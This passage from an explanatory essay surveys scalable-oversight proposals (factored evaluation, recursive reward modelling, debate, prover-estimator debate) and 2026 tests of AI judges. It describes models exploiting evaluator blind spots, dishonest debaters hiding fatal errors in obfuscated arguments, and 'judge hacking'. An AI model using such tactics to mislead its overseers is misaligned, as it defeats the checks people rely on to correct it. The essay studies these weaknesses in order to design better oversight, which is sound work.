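With factored evaluation, the model can find answers by any method, and the tree only has to rank them. But training pushes the model towards whatever the tree ranks highly. Christiano argues that an evaluator who fails 1% of the time barely changes the average reward, which holds when the failures are random. But if workers always miss maintenance costs that appear in an appendix, a model that designs transit plans can put the costs there every time. The tree therefore has to judge well on the answers most likely to mislead it, a pressure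 that doesn't arise when the tree only supplies examples to copy.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, doesn't need short-lived workers or pieces without context. A person can spend a week on the transit plan and read all of it, judging it with help from AI assistants, one of which might check the demand forecast and another the costs. Developers train each assistant in the same way, using simpler assistants to judge its work. The proposal does need the judging to get easier at each level. If a demand forecast is as hard to judge as the plan, giving the forecast to an assistant leaves a problem as hard as the original one.

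### What debate has to assume

Debate requires that the tree exist, but nobody has to build it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found it plausible that much of what a model knows is supported by a long argument in which a person could understand every step. They equate this with the factored cognition hypothesis, because a large HCH tree could then compute the answer. The model need not have used that argument to reach its conclusion.

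*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the calculation, the reviewer disputes a call to a library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can now settle the debate by looking up the version number, without reading the program.

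The judge here needs even less context than Ought's workers and doesn't have to find the decomposition, but the honest debater has to know where the opponent's argument goes wrong. The model's knowledge must also be of the right kind. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from patterns learned from data, and Barnes thought debate probably worked badly for learned patterns. For example, a physicist may feel that an approach will get messy because hundreds of earlier problems did, and have no further argument to offer a judge.

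### Supervising steps, and the pressure to stop

Some systems need only a fixed list of steps. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, gives the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help someone. The system searches for papers and checks whether each one studied similar people, was a randomised trial, and had an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest. People can check each step without waiting to see how the supplements affect the person who takes them.

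Supervising a system's steps requires only the modest version of the hypothesis, for the task at hand, if designers write the steps. If the system is to handle tasks its designers never considered, it has to find the steps itself, which requires a much stronger version. Where nobody can find suitable steps, developers have to train on results, and a thirty-year forecast has no result to train on until the thirty years are up.

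Developers may also abandon the steps even when they work. Ought acknowledged that adjusting all of a system's parts together can almost always improve it on any single measure. In the iron example, a developer could adjust the step that judges bias until users rate the final summaries more highly. The step might then reject studies that users don't like, and nobody could rely on it as a check for bias. In image recognition and language processing, end-to-end training replaced the early structured systems because it worked much better.

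This is why the competitive version of the hypothesis matters so much for alignment. If keeping steps readable makes a company's product weaker or more expensive, the company loses customers to competitors that don't keep theirs readable. Most of the world's AI systems could then be trained on results, even if every developer agreed that supervising steps was safer.

Ought hoped that a factored system could resist this, since one of its components could reject any change that blurred the others' roles. A commenter asked why the people running the system would include such a component when they were under pressure to improve results. The commenter put more hope in reuse, since a robot maker can combine a general vision network with a general action network much more cheaply than it can train a new network for every robot. That is a good economic reason for separate parts, but each part could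 still be a large network trained on results, with no steps inside it that a person could follow. Another reader of Ought's post thought scarce human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome.

The competition argument is weaker for tasks without quick results. For a thirty-year forecast, a rival system trained on results has none to learn from, unless its developers substitute something they can measure now, such as whether the forecast sounds convincing. Ought thought factored systems had their best chance on such tasks. It also expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to systems with supervised steps for the most important uses, provided someone had already worked out how to build them.

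### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics problems. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

For example, a quick test shows that 8,633 is not prime. If it were, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1, and it doesn't. The test gives no hint of what the factors are. A dishonest debater can still claim that 8,633 is prime and defend this by claiming that none of the possible divisors up to its square root, which is just under 93, divides it.

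```
8,633 is prime                              false
├── no number from 2 to 46 divides it       true
└── no number from 47 to 92 divides it      false
    ├── no number from 47 to 69 divides it  true
    └── no number from 70 to 92 divides it  false
```

The honest debater knows that one half must be wrong but has to guess which. At the bottom there are 91 claims, one for each possible divisor, and only the claim about 89 is false. Anyone could check them all. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, would require far too many checks, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number. Both debaters can be certain that the argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake.

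Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to defeat debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They were more worried that the trick has a general recipe. A debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can defend each assertion the same way, and after ten rounds has 1,024 steps with one error. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they studied.

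Now suppose the honest debater has a correct argument of 1,024 steps, and the opponent insists that it contains an error somewhere. The two debates look almost the same to the judge. In each, one side says the argument is sound, and the other says that one step is wrong but any given step is about 99.9% likely to be right. A judge who checks ten random steps of the false argument has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

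Amplification has the same problem. Barnes described the equivalent as a decomposition with subquestions that the model can't answer. A tree that uses such a decomposition and gets the wrong answer can look just like a tree with a good decomposition and the right answer, unless someone examines the whole tree.

The result greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Irving and colleagues' theorem that debate reaches PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, for which a debater can write out a proof short enough for a fast randomized checker to go through in full. Long arguments are also safe if they are robust, meaning that only many errors would overturn them. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument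 that is short or robust enough.

### Writing out the whole argument

An error can't stay hidden if the honest debater can read every line. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out what debate can achieve under this condition. Suppose a person could check an answer in T steps, some of which need human judgement. One debater writes out all T steps, the other names a step it disputes, and a person judges only that step.

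The honest debater can provably always win this game with only slightly more work than the T steps themselves take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. A person would have to read no more of a thousand-page contract than of a ten-page one, even though a misplaced comma anywhere in it could cost millions.

People don't always agree, so a second version allows for uncertain judgements. In the paper's example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. The model also has to predict what fraction of people would agree about the flaw, say three in four. If the opponent objects, the question goes to human raters, and the model wins if about three in four of them agree.

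This version also assumes that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by at most Kε, for some fairly small K. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². A conclusion that depends on a thousand judgements all being right is far from meeting this assumption. If each judgement goes from certain to 99.9% likely, the conclusion goes from certain to 37% likely, so K is more than 600. K² is then about 400,000, and checking all thousand judgements would take less work. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires millions of ratings of the disputed step, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the workload grows but is a poor guide to how much work a real debate would take.

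Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can accurately predict what people would say at every step, and they leave open what happens when people are wrong about some kinds of question. The most demanding requirement, and the one that concerns factored cognition, is that a model must produce a complete argument that a person could have checked from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can be infeasible even when the model's own reasoning is short. For instance, if the length of the human-checkable argument grows with the cube of the length of the model's reasoning, 10,000 steps for the model become a trillion for a person.

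### Estimates in place of objections

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, again examines only one path through a large argument. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, predicts whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. At the end of the path, a person's judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimates were, but only if it predicted the right direction.

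Suppose the prover defends the false claim that 8,633 is prime by dividing the possible divisors into ten ranges, and neither model can find the divisor. The estimator replies that one range contains a divisor and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. The prover can only guess which, and nine times out of ten it picks a range without a divisor, where the estimate was off by 10 percentage points. If it splits that range into ten and guesses again, the estimate is off by at most one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from the hidden error.

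Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable. They also proved that some estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, however the prover splits the claim, with not too much more computing power than the prover has.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ times ε of being wrong, for a small number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do would be overturned only by errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its 91 steps, ρ is 91, and an estimator can defeat it by giving each step about a one per cent chance of being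 wrong.

The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, including many that rest on long proofs, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematics and using debate where conclusions rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The transit plan falls between these cases. Its overall benefit to passengers may depend on dozens of considerations, none of them decisive, but a single flooded tunnel can ruin the plan.

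Stability also affects how long training takes. With five rounds and a ρ of 4, developers need on the order of 4⁵ debates, or about a thousand, to get a useful signal. With a ρ of 10, they need about 100,000. The formula for the estimator's work gives a factor of 128 for two subclaims per round and more than ten billion for ten.

Another weakness is that the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting estimates against the true answers, which is impractical because finding those answers would take exponential computing power. Training would have to find such an estimator another way. An earlier version of the paper also defined stability in a way that broke the main proof. Three of the paper's current authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

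Even with the repair, the prover has to know at least one stable way to split the problem that leads only to subclaims it can answer. The protocol removes the need to find hidden errors, but it doesn't settle whether good decompositions exist for the problems people care about.

### Where the proposals stand in 2026

Christiano had moved on to other research by December 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him. He had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and was now at the Alignment Research Center, though he still sat on Ought's board. One reason to look elsewhere came from his work with Barnes, in which they concluded that when a model's knowledge comes from patterns in data, people need a way to trust what it has learned without checking each answer by debate. They were already considering "learning the prior", a proposal for making a model's background assumptions explicit so that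 people can judge them.

Several debate experiments with language models as both debaters and judges have found some improvement in accuracy on standard datasets. In July 2026, a research update on training models through debate games reported more accurate proposals but also "judge hacking", a risk whenever a model learns from a judge's rewards. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, studies protocols in which a single model with no opponent convinces a checker about computations that include human judgement.

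All these methods depend at some point on a judge who can tell good work from bad, and for open-ended work that judge may soon have to be a model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgements they felt strongly about. For the 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, the estimated agreement was 77%.

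The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. Guessing would score between 40% and 60% about nineteen times out of twenty, so this is weak evidence of any skill. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but it chose correctly on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs, models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question.

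A reader of *TASTE* objected that the test gave neither the researchers nor the model a fair chance. By the reader's rough calculation, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A worker in Ought's tree faces similar limits, although each judge in *TASTE* saw the whole proposal.

Other tests from autumn 2026 found similar weaknesses. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) suggests that AI judges can reproduce people's average scores for research proposals without reliably telling stronger ones from weaker ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models were better at finding the directions researchers took than at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind expert reviews, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on how likely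 they were to succeed.

None of these tests splits a judgement among workers, so they don't show whether a tree would judge research better than one model does. *rTaste* (2026) comes closest, but it tests producing ideas rather than judging them. Agents read a new paper and proposed five cheap experiments, working either alone or as a research team. Amplification requires the team to do better than a single agent, but on average the teams' experiments were not measurably better than those of one agent using the same model.
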